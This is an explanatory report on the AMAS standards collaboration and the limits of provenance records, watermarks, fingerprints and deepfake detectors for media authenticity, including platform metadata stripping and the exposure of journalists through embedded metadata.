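# The limits of provenance and watermarking as promoted by the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS)

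## What AMAS promotes and how the techniques work

The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) is an international forum on determining where pictures, videos and sound recordings came from and whether someone has altered them. Three standards bodies lead it: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a United Nations agency), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). AMAS surveys technical standards in this field and advises governments on how to use them. It promotes tools including provenance records (information about where a media file came from and how it changed), watermarks (signals hidden in the content itself) and software that detects deepfakes (realistic media that AI has made or altered).

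Critics of these tools raise six main objections: people can remove watermarks, deepfake detectors make mistakes, online platforms strip provenance records from files, these records can expose journalists, adoption is uneven, and standards may arrive too late. Most of these critics write about the tools, and none is known to address AMAS by name. In July 2025, the trade press described AMAS rather than criticising it. Tech.eu's *Geneva sets standards for trust in the age of AI* (2025) summarised its first papers, and Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* relayed its case for global collaboration. AMAS's organisers planned to discuss some of the same doubts. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the agenda of the 2025 workshop that presented those papers also included how effective watermarking, provenance and deepfake detection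 are, and what gaps remain.

### A forum that maps standards

AMAS grew out of a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking, held on 31 May 2024 during ITU's AI for Good Global Summit. ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* lists the decision to create a joint forum among the workshop's key outcomes. The participants include the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes a specification for provenance records, as well as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the human rights group WITNESS. *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* (Sala, 2025) also lists Adobe, Microsoft and Shutterstock, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and research institutes in Germany and Switzerland. Alessandra Sala chairs AMAS and works at Shutterstock, which sells stock images.

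Under ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, AMAS provides a forum, maps existing standards, identifies gaps and supports government policy. It may recommend existing standards, but nothing in the terms allows it to issue its own. Another body, following its own procedures, has to fill any gaps AMAS finds.

AMAS promotes standards as well as cataloguing them. The same terms give its policy group the job of advocating for the adoption of standards in policy frameworks, and some of the people who catalogue the specifications also write them. C2PA and the JPEG committee, which is responsible for the image format, both have seats on AMAS's management. The convenor of JPEG and a senior architect at Adobe, one of the companies that steer C2PA, lead the technical work together. This brings in people who know the technology well, but it also makes a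 flaw in C2PA's specification partly AMAS's problem, though only to the extent that AMAS's advice depends on the flawed part.

### The papers of 2025 and 2026

AMAS published its first two papers on 11 July 2025. The press release, carried by EEJournal (2025), described them as recommendations "to guide the governance of AI globally". However, each paper opens with a disclaimer that the secretariats of IEC, ISO and ITU prepared the text, that the views are the authors' own, and that the paper did not go through any formal approval process. According to the disclaimer, readers should not treat the paper as an official standard or as an endorsement by the three bodies' members.

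The bilingual edition of the technical paper, the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, describes 34 specifications and sorts them into five clusters: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations, and watermarking. The entries range from C2PA's specification to robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask web crawlers to stay away. Only one entry, a draft set of criteria for rating services that check videos, is mainly about detection, although the terms of reference include mapping deepfake detection. The paper therefore covers how to label media much more fully than what to do with unlabelled media. As next steps, it proposes harmonising overlapping standards, building frameworks that work together, exploring new watermarks for synthetic media, and encouraging adoption through education and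 pilot projects.

The policy paper *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025) is aimed at regulators and groups its advice under the headings prevent, detect and respond. Prevention covers labels, watermarks, provenance tools, risk assessment and public education. Detection covers technical tools for finding manipulated content, which Buttle and Parokkil expect to lead to a "back and forth war" with people trying to evade detection. Response covers legal penalties, ways to dispute a decision, and bans on platforms that repeatedly host infringing content.

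Buttle and Parokkil recommend that governments build this framework on international standards, help to write those standards, and consider a scheme for testing and certifying authentication tools. Governments could also ask developers to consider secure timestamps, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods that reveal tampering while preserving users' privacy. One of the accompanying aids is a colour-coded matrix of standards and regulations, based on the principle that a larger set gives more assurance. But extra standards help when they catch different failures. If a platform deletes all attached records, for example, three ways of attaching a record to a file are worth little more than one.

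AMAS announced a second pair of papers around its July 2026 summit. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala describes one as a policy paper on the emerging law of generative AI in different regions, including where governments' approaches have begun to converge, and the other as an update of the technical paper. The policy work now focuses less on laying out a regulator's options and more on tracking what governments do. Sala also wants lawmakers to make media literacy a formal cornerstone of legislation on AI and deepfakes, and argues that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone. Public education had a smaller role in the 2025 framework, which listed its benefit as fewer accidental breaches of copyright.

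### One image, four techniques

Suppose a company's image generator produces a picture of a flooded high street, and the company wants others to be able to find out that the picture is synthetic.

An image generator can create a signed record when it saves a picture. The record states which software made the picture, when, and that AI was involved. The software then computes a hash of the image data, a fixed-length number that summarizes the data. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash is 256 bits long, changing a single pixel gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The software adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the company behind the generator should hold. The signature is *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), where *sk* is the private key and *m* is the finished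 record. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone with access to *sk* signed exactly that record.

A forger can easily make a new pair of keys, so the company adds a signing certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the company. The viewer's software keeps its own list of trusted authorities, which the forger cannot edit. To check the flood picture, the software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to that list. Any such system needs a separate source of trust. In a draft ITU framework for signed video, which the Japanese Standards Association edition also describes, the recipient obtains the public key by an independent route, such as a third-party trust centre, and never from the video stream.

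C2PA calls its version of this record Content Credentials. If someone crops the picture with software that supports the format, the software can add a new signed entry describing the crop. If they crop it with other software and the old record survives, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The failure shows that something changed, but not whether the change was innocent.

A watermark is instead embedded in the pixels. In a simple textbook design, a secret key generates a pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel. The image generator adds this pattern to the picture, which shifts each brightness value by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for anyone to see. A detector with the same key subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its pattern value and averages the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative products nearly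 cancel. For one million pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the average is within about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05 of zero. In the marked picture it is near 1, about twenty times further from zero. Many newer schemes use neural networks to write and read the pattern, and some hide a short code in it, but the detector still has to match the scheme that made the mark.

The company can also compute a fingerprint of the picture without altering it. One basic method shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour on the right, which yields 64 bits. A resized or recompressed copy will usually differ in only a few bits, while an unrelated picture will differ in about half. The fingerprint can therefore match altered copies, unlike the hash, which changes completely at the slightest edit. The company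 stores the fingerprint in a database next to the signed record, and anyone who finds a copy of the picture without its record can search for a close match. Buttle and Parokkil call the combination of signed record, watermark and fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

A deepfake detector doesn't need the company's cooperation. Its developers train a model on many authentic and AI-made images until it can tell them apart by statistical traces, such as odd textures or noise patterns. The model gives the flood picture a score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which they call an image synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

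| Technique | What a positive result supports | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Someone with the named party's key signed this exact file and the statements about it | With no record: nobody signed the file, or the record got lost on the way |
| Watermark | A tool using this particular scheme probably made or marked the image | The detector did not find its own kind of mark; a different generator may have made the image, or editing may have damaged the mark |
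| Fingerprint | The image closely resembles one in the database, whose entry may lead to the original record | Nobody has registered a similar image in that database |
| Deepfake detector | The image has traces like those of the AI-made images in the training data | The image looks more like the authentic ones, which can also happen with a generator the model has never met |

Readers are most likely to misread the right-hand column, because they may take a picture without a mark for a photograph. How reasonable that is depends on how many AI images carry marks. If half the images in a feed are synthetic, and half of those have a watermark while no authentic image does, one in three unmarked images is synthetic. If 95 per cent of the synthetic images had readable marks, the figure would fall to about one in twenty. Neither calculation helps much with someone who sets out to deceive, because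 they will choose a generator that adds no mark.

### Why a valid signature is not a true picture

A valid signature supports the claims that a file is unchanged since signing and that the named party signed it. It does not support the claim that what the file depicts is true, although people often confuse the three.

The hash provides very strong evidence of integrity. The evidence of identity is a little weaker, because it depends on the company keeping its key secret and on the certificate authority having checked who the company is. Buttle and Parokkil acknowledge that there is no globally accepted framework for digital identity, which makes it hard to validate people and organisations reliably, particularly across borders.

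The checks don't establish that a picture is true. The picture of the flood passes all of them, although the flood never happened. Its record shows anyone who opens it that AI was used, but that disclosure is the company's own statement. A dishonest signer could write "taken with a camera" in the same place, and the signature would still pass verification. A real photograph can also mislead. A photographer might sign a photograph of a flood in 2019, and a stranger might post it unaltered as this morning's news. The post would be false even though the file is intact and the photographer did sign it. An accurate date in the record would reveal this, but only if the record is still attached and the reader looks.

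Buttle and Parokkil call this "false context" in their annex and describe such images as low-tech but still powerful misinformation. They also list misleading headlines, satire that readers take literally and advertising disguised as journalism. None of these requires tampering with a file. Provenance is more effective against fabricated pictures and impostors who use a news agency's branding, since an impostor without the agency's key cannot produce its signature.

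AMAS sometimes promises more than that in public. Sala wrote in 2025 of a world where creators and consumers "can trust what they see, hear, and share", which no signature can guarantee. Provenance is easier to defend as a kind of byline, which tells readers who stands behind a picture, and so whose honesty they have to judge and whom they can question. Some of AMAS's recent work is closer to this view. In 2026 its young researchers built AMITO, a tool that lets people forward a suspicious image or video on WhatsApp or Telegram. It checks provenance signals, metadata, signs of manipulation and open-source evidence. According to Sala's *From deepfakes to digital trust*, the user gets a verdict, an explanation of the evidence and the uncertainties, and advice on what to do next.

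## How far watermarks and deepfake detectors can be relied on

Watermark readers and deepfake detectors both need a threshold above which a score counts as a positive. The detection rate is the share of marked or synthetic images that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked or authentic images that do.

With the textbook watermark described earlier, unmarked pictures typically score within 0.05 of zero, and pictures with an intact mark score near 1. If the chance errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.24 produces about one false alarm per million unmarked pictures. If compression and resizing weaken the mark until a typical copy scores only 0.28, the same threshold catches about 80 per cent of copies. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag one unmarked picture in twenty.

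### What an alarm is worth

How far an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common synthetic images are. In a hypothetical feed of 100,000 images, 2 per cent are made by AI. A deepfake detector catches 95 per cent of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. A watermark test catches 80 per cent of the synthetic images and wrongly flags one in a million of the rest.

| Test | Synthetic images caught | Synthetic images missed | Authentic images flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
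|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detector | 1,900 | 100 | 4,900 | about 28% |
| Watermark test | 1,600 | 400 | about 0.1 | over 99.99% |

The detector finds more of the synthetic images than the watermark test does, but nearly three quarters of the images it flags are authentic. Even if it classified 99 per cent of each kind of image correctly, a third of the images it flagged would be authentic. A platform that labels posts automatically would do better with the watermark test. A newsroom that checks every flagged picture by hand might prefer the detector, because it misses only 100 synthetic images.

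False positive rates as low as one in a million come mostly from calculation. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) examined a watermark that hides 256 bits in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. An unmarked image should match about half of the bits by chance, and requiring 167 matches brings the calculated chance of a false match to about six in ten million. The calculation treats each bit as a fair coin toss. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its own watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn that bits often do not behave this way, and they measure errors on large sets of images instead. The unmarked images in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark did fit the coin-toss model closely, but there were only 85 of them, too few to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 4 per cent by observation alone.

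The rule for deciding whether an image is marked can matter as much as the watermark. TrustMark, Adobe's openly released watermark, includes an error-correcting code, which repairs damaged messages but sometimes also turns the random bits of an unmarked image into a valid message. The detectors for its four versions reported a watermark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, counting an image if any of four copies of it triggered the detector. When Kazempourradi and colleagues instead compared the same bits with the message they expected, they got no false matches. But this check requires knowing which message to expect. If a service compares an image with a million registered messages, a guaranteed false-match rate of one in a million per message is no longer enough, because each comparison is another chance of a false match.

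### Invisibility, capacity and robustness

A durable watermark would be easy to design if nobody minded seeing it. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between image quality, robustness and payload (the number of bits the mark carries). They asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, and collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking scheme. StegaStamp, an older research watermark that withstands many kinds of editing very well, left the most visible flaws.

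Capacity competes with the other two because a longer message leaves less of the picture to carry each bit. ChunkySeal hides 1,024 bits, and it got about a fifth of them wrong after routine JPEG compression on the hardest set of images in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark. Short messages are more likely to repeat when they are drawn at random. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, carries 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different messages, yet in a trial with randomly drawn messages and only 200 recordings, two recordings received the same one.

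The number of bits a watermark needs depends on its use. One reliable signal is enough to label content as made by AI, but a mark used to recover a lost provenance record, as in Durable Content Credentials, has to identify one record among many. At one low-visibility setting, Kazempourradi and colleagues could confirm an expected 256-bit message in every compressed image, but they recovered all 256 bits correctly in only 32 per cent of them. A damaged mark can therefore be enough to show that an image is synthetic even when it can't identify the image's record.

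### Ordinary editing and deliberate attack

Most images lose quality without anyone meaning to hide anything, as people crop them, add captions and send them through messaging apps that compress them. Using 10,000 images and 30 common edits, Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. With the false positive rate set at 0.1 per cent, it detected 99.98 per cent of watermarked images, and 99.72 per cent when they applied each edit at its harshest. Seven rival configurations detected about 66 to 91 per cent under the milder conditions.

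These figures are impressive, but the developers chose the edits and had trained their system to withstand a wide range of them, while the rival systems ran on their default settings. In the imaginary feed, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would also flag 98 authentic images. Even if every synthetic image carried the mark, about one in twenty flagged images would be authentic.

Independent results for openly available watermarks are more mixed, and whether a watermark survives normal use depends on the watermark and the use. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, the better image watermarks all survived compression, resizing, blur and changes of brightness, but not all survived cropping. When only the middle quarter of the picture remained, the decoders for TrustMark and another widely used scheme did no better than guessing, while a scheme designed to work on small regions still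 recovered 96 per cent of its bits. Reducing audio to telephone quality made one version of AudioSeal unreadable but barely affected another.

A deliberate attacker can choose the alteration that a watermark withstands least well. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, from compression to methods designed to erase marks, allowing one false positive in 10,000. No watermark withstood every alteration. Many recent ones survived moderate everyday edits, but rotating the image by an odd angle defeated many otherwise sturdy schemes. Regeneration, in which another AI model redraws the picture, did the most damage.

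Marks that a generator builds into an image as it creates it survived regeneration much better than marks added afterwards. Companies that run generators can use built-in marks, but nobody can use them to mark an existing photograph. SynthID adds its mark afterwards, so it can work with any generator. The evidence for built-in marks is also fairly new. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, noted that researchers had not yet comprehensively studied how robust one major family of them is. Abud and colleagues have since narrowed that gap, but their results cover the attacks of 2026, and a single effective attack is enough to defeat a mark.

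### The argument that no watermark can withstand everyone

Regeneration changes the picture, sometimes noticeably. This matters much less to someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood than to someone who wants to keep one exact image.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, built a general argument on this observation. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two premises:

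- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough chain of them can reach any part of the space of good outputs, so that the result no longer depends on the starting point.

The conclusion follows from the need to avoid false alarms, because a test that rarely flags unmarked work must leave most good outputs unflagged. If an attacker keeps changing a marked output until it is in effect a random good output, the result will probably carry no mark. The attacker can do this without the secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

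Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks and brought the average detection score below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones. The researchers also expected the premises to become easier to meet as AI improves, reasoning that checking good work is easier than producing it.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both premises, again on text. If a chain of changes removes all trace of its starting point, nobody should be able to tell which of two original texts an altered one came from. Language models identified the right original in all 4,555 trials, which involved up to 1,000 changes. The results also weakened the premise about judging quality. Against human judgements of 795 altered texts, the best automated judge scored about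 77 per cent on a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts. The attacks removed the watermark in 26 per cent of cases on average, but in only about 10 per cent when counting only texts that people judged to be as good as before.

This weakens the claim that removal is practical for anyone who tries. It does not show that watermarks are safe, because an attack can succeed even where the theorem does not guarantee it. A text can lose its watermark and still be recognisably based on the original. The automated judges were also models from 2024 or earlier, and better ones would make the attack easier. A success rate of 10 per cent would be too low for a student with one essay to hand in, but perhaps not for a propagandist who has thousands of posts to choose from and can find out which ones no longer carry a detectable watermark. For images, the more specialised attacks that Abud and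 colleagues tested already defeat many schemes, whether or not the theorem's premises hold.

### Forged marks and false accusations

An attacker can also add an AI company's watermark to authentic media. For example, an official who wants to discredit a resident's real photograph of a flooded street could have a watermarked copy made. Anyone who tests that copy will find apparently strong evidence that the photograph is synthetic. This is one kind of reversal attack, a manipulation that makes authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. Microsoft has examined such attacks in its tests of combined methods.

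The very low false positive rates quoted for watermarks measure how often an ordinary photograph happens to resemble a marked one, not how well a watermark resists deliberate forgery. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes research in which attackers produced convincing forgeries without the secret key. Resisting removal also conflicts with resisting forgery, because a watermark reader that tolerates small edits may still accept a mark after someone has changed a small but important detail. Fritz suggests using a strict watermark for secure verification and a more tolerant one for general detection.

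Gowal and colleagues train SynthID so that each mark depends on its image, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one picture to another. They also propose checking an image against fingerprints of the company's past output. A resident's photograph with a forged mark would then fail the check, because the generator never produced anything like it. But the company would have to keep those fingerprints, and both the cost and the number of accidental matches grow with the database.

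If everyone can use a watermark reader, journalists can check images for themselves, but attackers can also test their forgeries until one passes. In October 2025 Google was offering its verification service to trusted testers. Fritz prefers methods that stay secure even when outsiders know how they work, because secrecy limits independent scrutiny. For now, a person accused on the basis of a watermark may have to rely on the company that runs the test.

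### Raising the cost of deception

Fritz's October 2025 study found no technique that completely solves the problem in every setting. Fritz rated current watermarks "moderately robust", expected a continuing contest between designers and attackers, and criticised the field's lack of common benchmarks and experience of real deployment. The 2026 benchmarks partly address the lack of common benchmarks, and their results support Fritz's rating.

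The developers do not really dispute this. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they try to make important attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. They can, for example, limit how often outsiders query the reader, and they can update the reader when a new attack appears. But they cannot update the mark in an image that is already circulating, so a weakness in how the mark was made stays with every copy, and the company must keep supporting old versions.

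Watermarks can still help identify synthetic content shared by people who are careless or not trying to deceive anyone, such as a user who downloads a synthetic picture, crops it a little and posts it without a label. Zhang and colleagues also concede that weak watermarks are useful for keeping AI output out of training data, tracing exact copies and making misinformation less convenient to produce, but not for stopping a determined attacker, who can also choose a generator that adds no watermark.

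The disagreement is therefore mostly about what regulators may rely on watermarks for. It is reasonable to label an image because it carries a watermark, provided that people can contest the label, but not to treat an image as authentic because it lacks one. Fritz recommends that companies attach both a signed record and a watermark, and that platforms and authorities keep deepfake detectors as a fallback for content that has neither.

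### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar material

According to Fritz, many deepfake detectors correctly classify between 80 and 99 per cent of images when the test images resemble those they were trained on. They do worse on images from a new generator, and small or blurred pictures are harder to classify because they contain fewer of the traces that detectors rely on. Fritz cites a 2024 assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, which also found that detectors perform worse on unfamiliar methods of forgery. An attacker can also sharply lower a detector's confidence by making changes too slight for people to see.

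These weaknesses were already known at the 2024 workshop that led to AMAS. ITU's report on the event describes the move from swapping faces in real footage to generating whole scenes from text, and predicts that this will make authenticity harder to judge. A fully synthetic scene lacks the seams around a replaced face that some detectors are trained to find.

The usual measures of a detector can misrepresent how it would perform in practice. According to ITU, Li Wenyu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the workshop that assessors usually rely on accuracy, average precision and the area under the curve. Accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly. In the feed with 2 per cent synthetic images, a program that labelled every image authentic would be 98 per cent accurate without detecting any synthetic ones, while the detector in the worked example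 would be only 95 per cent accurate. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen synthetic image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. It covers every possible threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable. For that reason, Gowal and colleagues found it too insensitive for their watermark and instead reported the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.

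One answer is to use a detector to select images for people to review and let them decide which are synthetic. In the worked example, reviewers would examine 6,800 images instead of 100,000, and more than a quarter of those would be synthetic. Fritz favours this approach, along with combining several detectors, because wrongly calling a real video fake can damage trust in true reports and harm whoever published them. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the share of correct alarms would rise from 28 to about 88 per cent. The real gain would be smaller because detectors trained on similar images tend to fail on the same ones. Reviewers likewise add most when they bring evidence the detector did not have, such as the original file, a witness or a second view of the scene. Gathering that evidence takes time, and reviewers would still not see the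 100 synthetic images that the detector missed.

Buyers also need a way to compare detection services. ITU is working on one called H.VADS, the draft on video checking listed among the 34 specifications in AMAS's technical paper. China Telecom, Zhejiang Lab and Zhejiang University proposed it in January 2025 (ITU, *Proposed new work item on "Assessment criteria for video authenticity detection services"*, 2025). ITU listed a draft later that month (ITU, 2025), and in May it posted a reply from its security study group that still called H.VADS a new work item (ITU, 2025). A separate ITU project, *Security evaluation methodology for DeepFake detection model*, is to set out threats, measurements and test scenarios for detectors of manipulated images, video and sound. ITU plans to complete it in early 2028.

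Assessment criteria could stop suppliers from using a flattering test to sell a weak detector, though they will not improve the detector itself. To do that, the criteria would have to require suppliers to report a false positive rate at a stated threshold, as well as results on compressed copies and on output from generators not used in the detector's training. ITU has restricted the H.VADS draft to its members, so outside researchers cannot yet check whether it includes any of these requirements.

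## Metadata that is stripped, and metadata that identifies journalists

A signed record avoids the error rates of watermarks and deepfake detectors, because a signature either passes the check or fails it. However, the record is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost. If it survives, anyone who receives the file can read it, including people the photographer may need to hide from.

### How a record disappears

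A JPEG file holds the compressed picture and, in separate segments, details such as the camera model, the location and any Content Credentials. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform's software typically decodes the picture, shrinks it, recompresses it and writes a new file. The new file contains only the picture unless the software also copies the other segments. A screenshot has the same effect. This loss is called metadata stripping, and it often happens without anyone intending to hide anything.

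To preserve a picture's provenance record through recompression, a platform would have to check the record on arrival and then sign a new entry describing what it did to the picture. If it only copied the old record into the new file, the hash in the record would no longer match, because recompression changes the picture data.

C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that its design reveals tampering but does not protect against complete removal of the record. An altered photograph that keeps its old record fails the check, which at least gives a warning. Deleting the record leaves an ordinary unsigned file, and such files are so common that a missing record is not evidence of anything. In July 2026 the International Press Telecommunications Council, which develops metadata standards for news, found a C2PA record in only 15 of the 6,845 images it had fetched, according to its *C2PA content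 credentials*.

### What platforms did with labelled files

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials identified it as AI-generated. They then posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, but viewers had to click to see the notice in the description, and it did not mention AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

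That test used a single video. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

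Labelling had improved by March, when LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's tools. In October, two of the three had shown nothing on the Post's Sora video. But Indicator counted labels, and a platform can read a record, add a label and still delete the record, leaving viewers unable to inspect the details.

Many of the remaining failures came from mismatched formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that Google and OpenAI put their AI disclosure inside a C2PA record, while Meta put it in ordinary, unsigned metadata. Instagram read only the unsigned metadata, and LinkedIn read only C2PA. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the disclosure in both places.

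These results fit one of the complaints about C2PA in the study for the European Commission. Fritz describes a complicated standard, developed largely behind closed doors, with several layers of data formats, some of which seem to do the same job. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, puts more of the blame on the platforms. He told Indicator that they have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Both explanations could be right, since a company that cared more would spend more on overcoming the difficulties.

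Fritz writes that platforms strip metadata because of file size and privacy. A C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the media it describes. Storage alone is a weak reason for a large platform to strip these records, because 10 kilobytes for each of a billion images comes to 10 terabytes, which is little for a company that hosts video. Sending the record with every view would cost more than storing it, but the platform could send it only to people who ask for it.

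Privacy is a better reason to strip metadata. Many users do not know that phones can write a photograph's location into the file. A platform that deletes all metadata protects them from strangers, though the platform has already received the information. Neither reason explains a missing label, because a platform can read the provenance record before deleting it. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms do read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Google told the Post that adoption would take time. Some laws will soon require large platforms to keep such records, which would not solve the privacy problem.

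### Recovering a stripped record

In AMAS's policy paper, Buttle and Parokkil describe Durable Content Credentials as the remedy. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, software adds the watermark's identifier and the fingerprint to the record before signing it, then attaches one copy to the file and stores another on a remote server. If the attached copy disappears, the watermark or, failing that, a fingerprint search can lead back to the stored one.

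In February 2026 Microsoft, which helped to found C2PA, published an assessment of this combination, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026). It assumes favourable conditions, in which an AI company creates and signs an image on its own secure servers, uses all three techniques and links them in its databases. It then lists the results a checker could get after various attacks and errors. The attached record can be absent, present with a matching hash, or present with a mismatched hash. The watermark reader and the fingerprint search can each return five results, including a failure to connect. Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations, of which 20 allowed a high-confidence result.

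| State of the attached record | Combinations | High-confidence results |
|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Absent | 22 | 2 |

In all four high-confidence cases without a valid attached record, the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. Recovering a record this way therefore gives high confidence only if someone removed or replaced the attached record and left the picture data untouched. A platform that strips the record usually also recompresses the picture. The watermark may still lead to the stored record, but that record describes an earlier version of the picture. Nobody can tell from the failed hash check whether the platform shrank the picture or someone painted a person out of it.

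The table counts kinds of outcome, so it does not mean that a third of images would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to carry no usable signal until C2PA is more common. Some of the other 40 combinations are still useful. An investigator who recovers the record of a recompressed picture may be able to compare the copy with the original by eye. A fingerprint can also help with this, but it never produced a high-confidence result by itself because different pictures can share the same fingerprint.

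For news photographs, conditions are often worse than the assessment assumed. The owner of an ordinary computer can change the program that writes the record, or use its key to sign false statements. The signature would still show that the file had not changed since signing, but the statement that a camera took the picture might be false. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera cannot provide high confidence, and they recommend secure hardware that the owner cannot alter. They find the problem easier to manage on current phones than on computers.

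High confidence also depends on the signing certificate. Fritz criticises C2PA for accepting signatures even when the certificate has expired or its issuer has revoked it. Revocation is the more serious concern, because issuers revoke certificates when someone steals the key. Expiry matters less, since a photograph signed in 2026 should still pass in 2030 if a trusted timestamp shows that the certificate was valid at signing. C2PA's conformance programme, which began in 2025, now governs how certificates are issued and revoked and maintains a list of trusted signers. This answers part of the criticism, but Fritz also objects that certificates can be expensive, which is a bigger obstacle for a freelance photographer than for a company like Microsoft.

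### When a true record misleads

An attacker can make a real photograph look synthetic by forging a watermark, but can also do so without forging anything. Young and colleagues describe one reversal attack in which the attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to an authentic photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the image. If a platform then shows only a label that mentions AI, viewers may dismiss a real event as invented.

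Young and colleagues' remedy is to show viewers which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. Those details are in the full record, so stripping the metadata makes this attack more effective. The watermark may survive and trigger the label when viewers can no longer see how much of the picture changed. However, a thumbnail can expose a witness whose face the photographer had blurred.

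Young and colleagues advise that makers of checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Tools that do show weaker results should distinguish them clearly, and companies should make the weaker signals available to forensic investigators. Withholding weaker results from the public would prevent some false accusations but leave many recompressed images without a public label. Platforms could avoid much of that loss by checking the record at upload, before they alter the picture. Young and colleagues also suggest that platforms explore adding their own signed record when they transform a file.

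They also recommend that platforms let users download the complete record. This would help fact-checkers, but platforms would no longer protect the people whose details the record contains.

### The filmmaker's clip

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses seven invented scenarios to show how provenance records could expose people. The human rights group nonetheless takes part in AMAS and belongs to C2PA, whose own assessment of possible harms drew on WITNESS's work. At the launch in July 2026, the lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

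Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes the report at length and notes that WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules. It begins with the case of a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She sends the clip to a press freedom organisation abroad without giving her name, but the file's metadata contains it.

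Desai, a product manager at Adobe, told users of its photo program Lightroom that Content Credentials were off by default. But a user on the same forum complained in June 2025 that anyone who turned them on could not replace the name from their Adobe account with another. Some records also carry a verified name. *More C2PA* (Bray, 2025) examines an image whose record named Bray as its producer. Adobe had confirmed the name through LinkedIn, which relied on a company that checks government identity documents.

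Even if the filmmaker finds the setting and removes her name, the signing certificate may still identify her. If she has her own certificate and used it for a film released under her name, anyone can match the two files. If the software company signs for all its customers, the certificate reveals only which product she used, but that can be enough to identify her when few people use it. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights organisation hides its name on footage from a conflict zone, but an opponent links the footage to the organisation because its public archive carries the signature of the same unusual tool.

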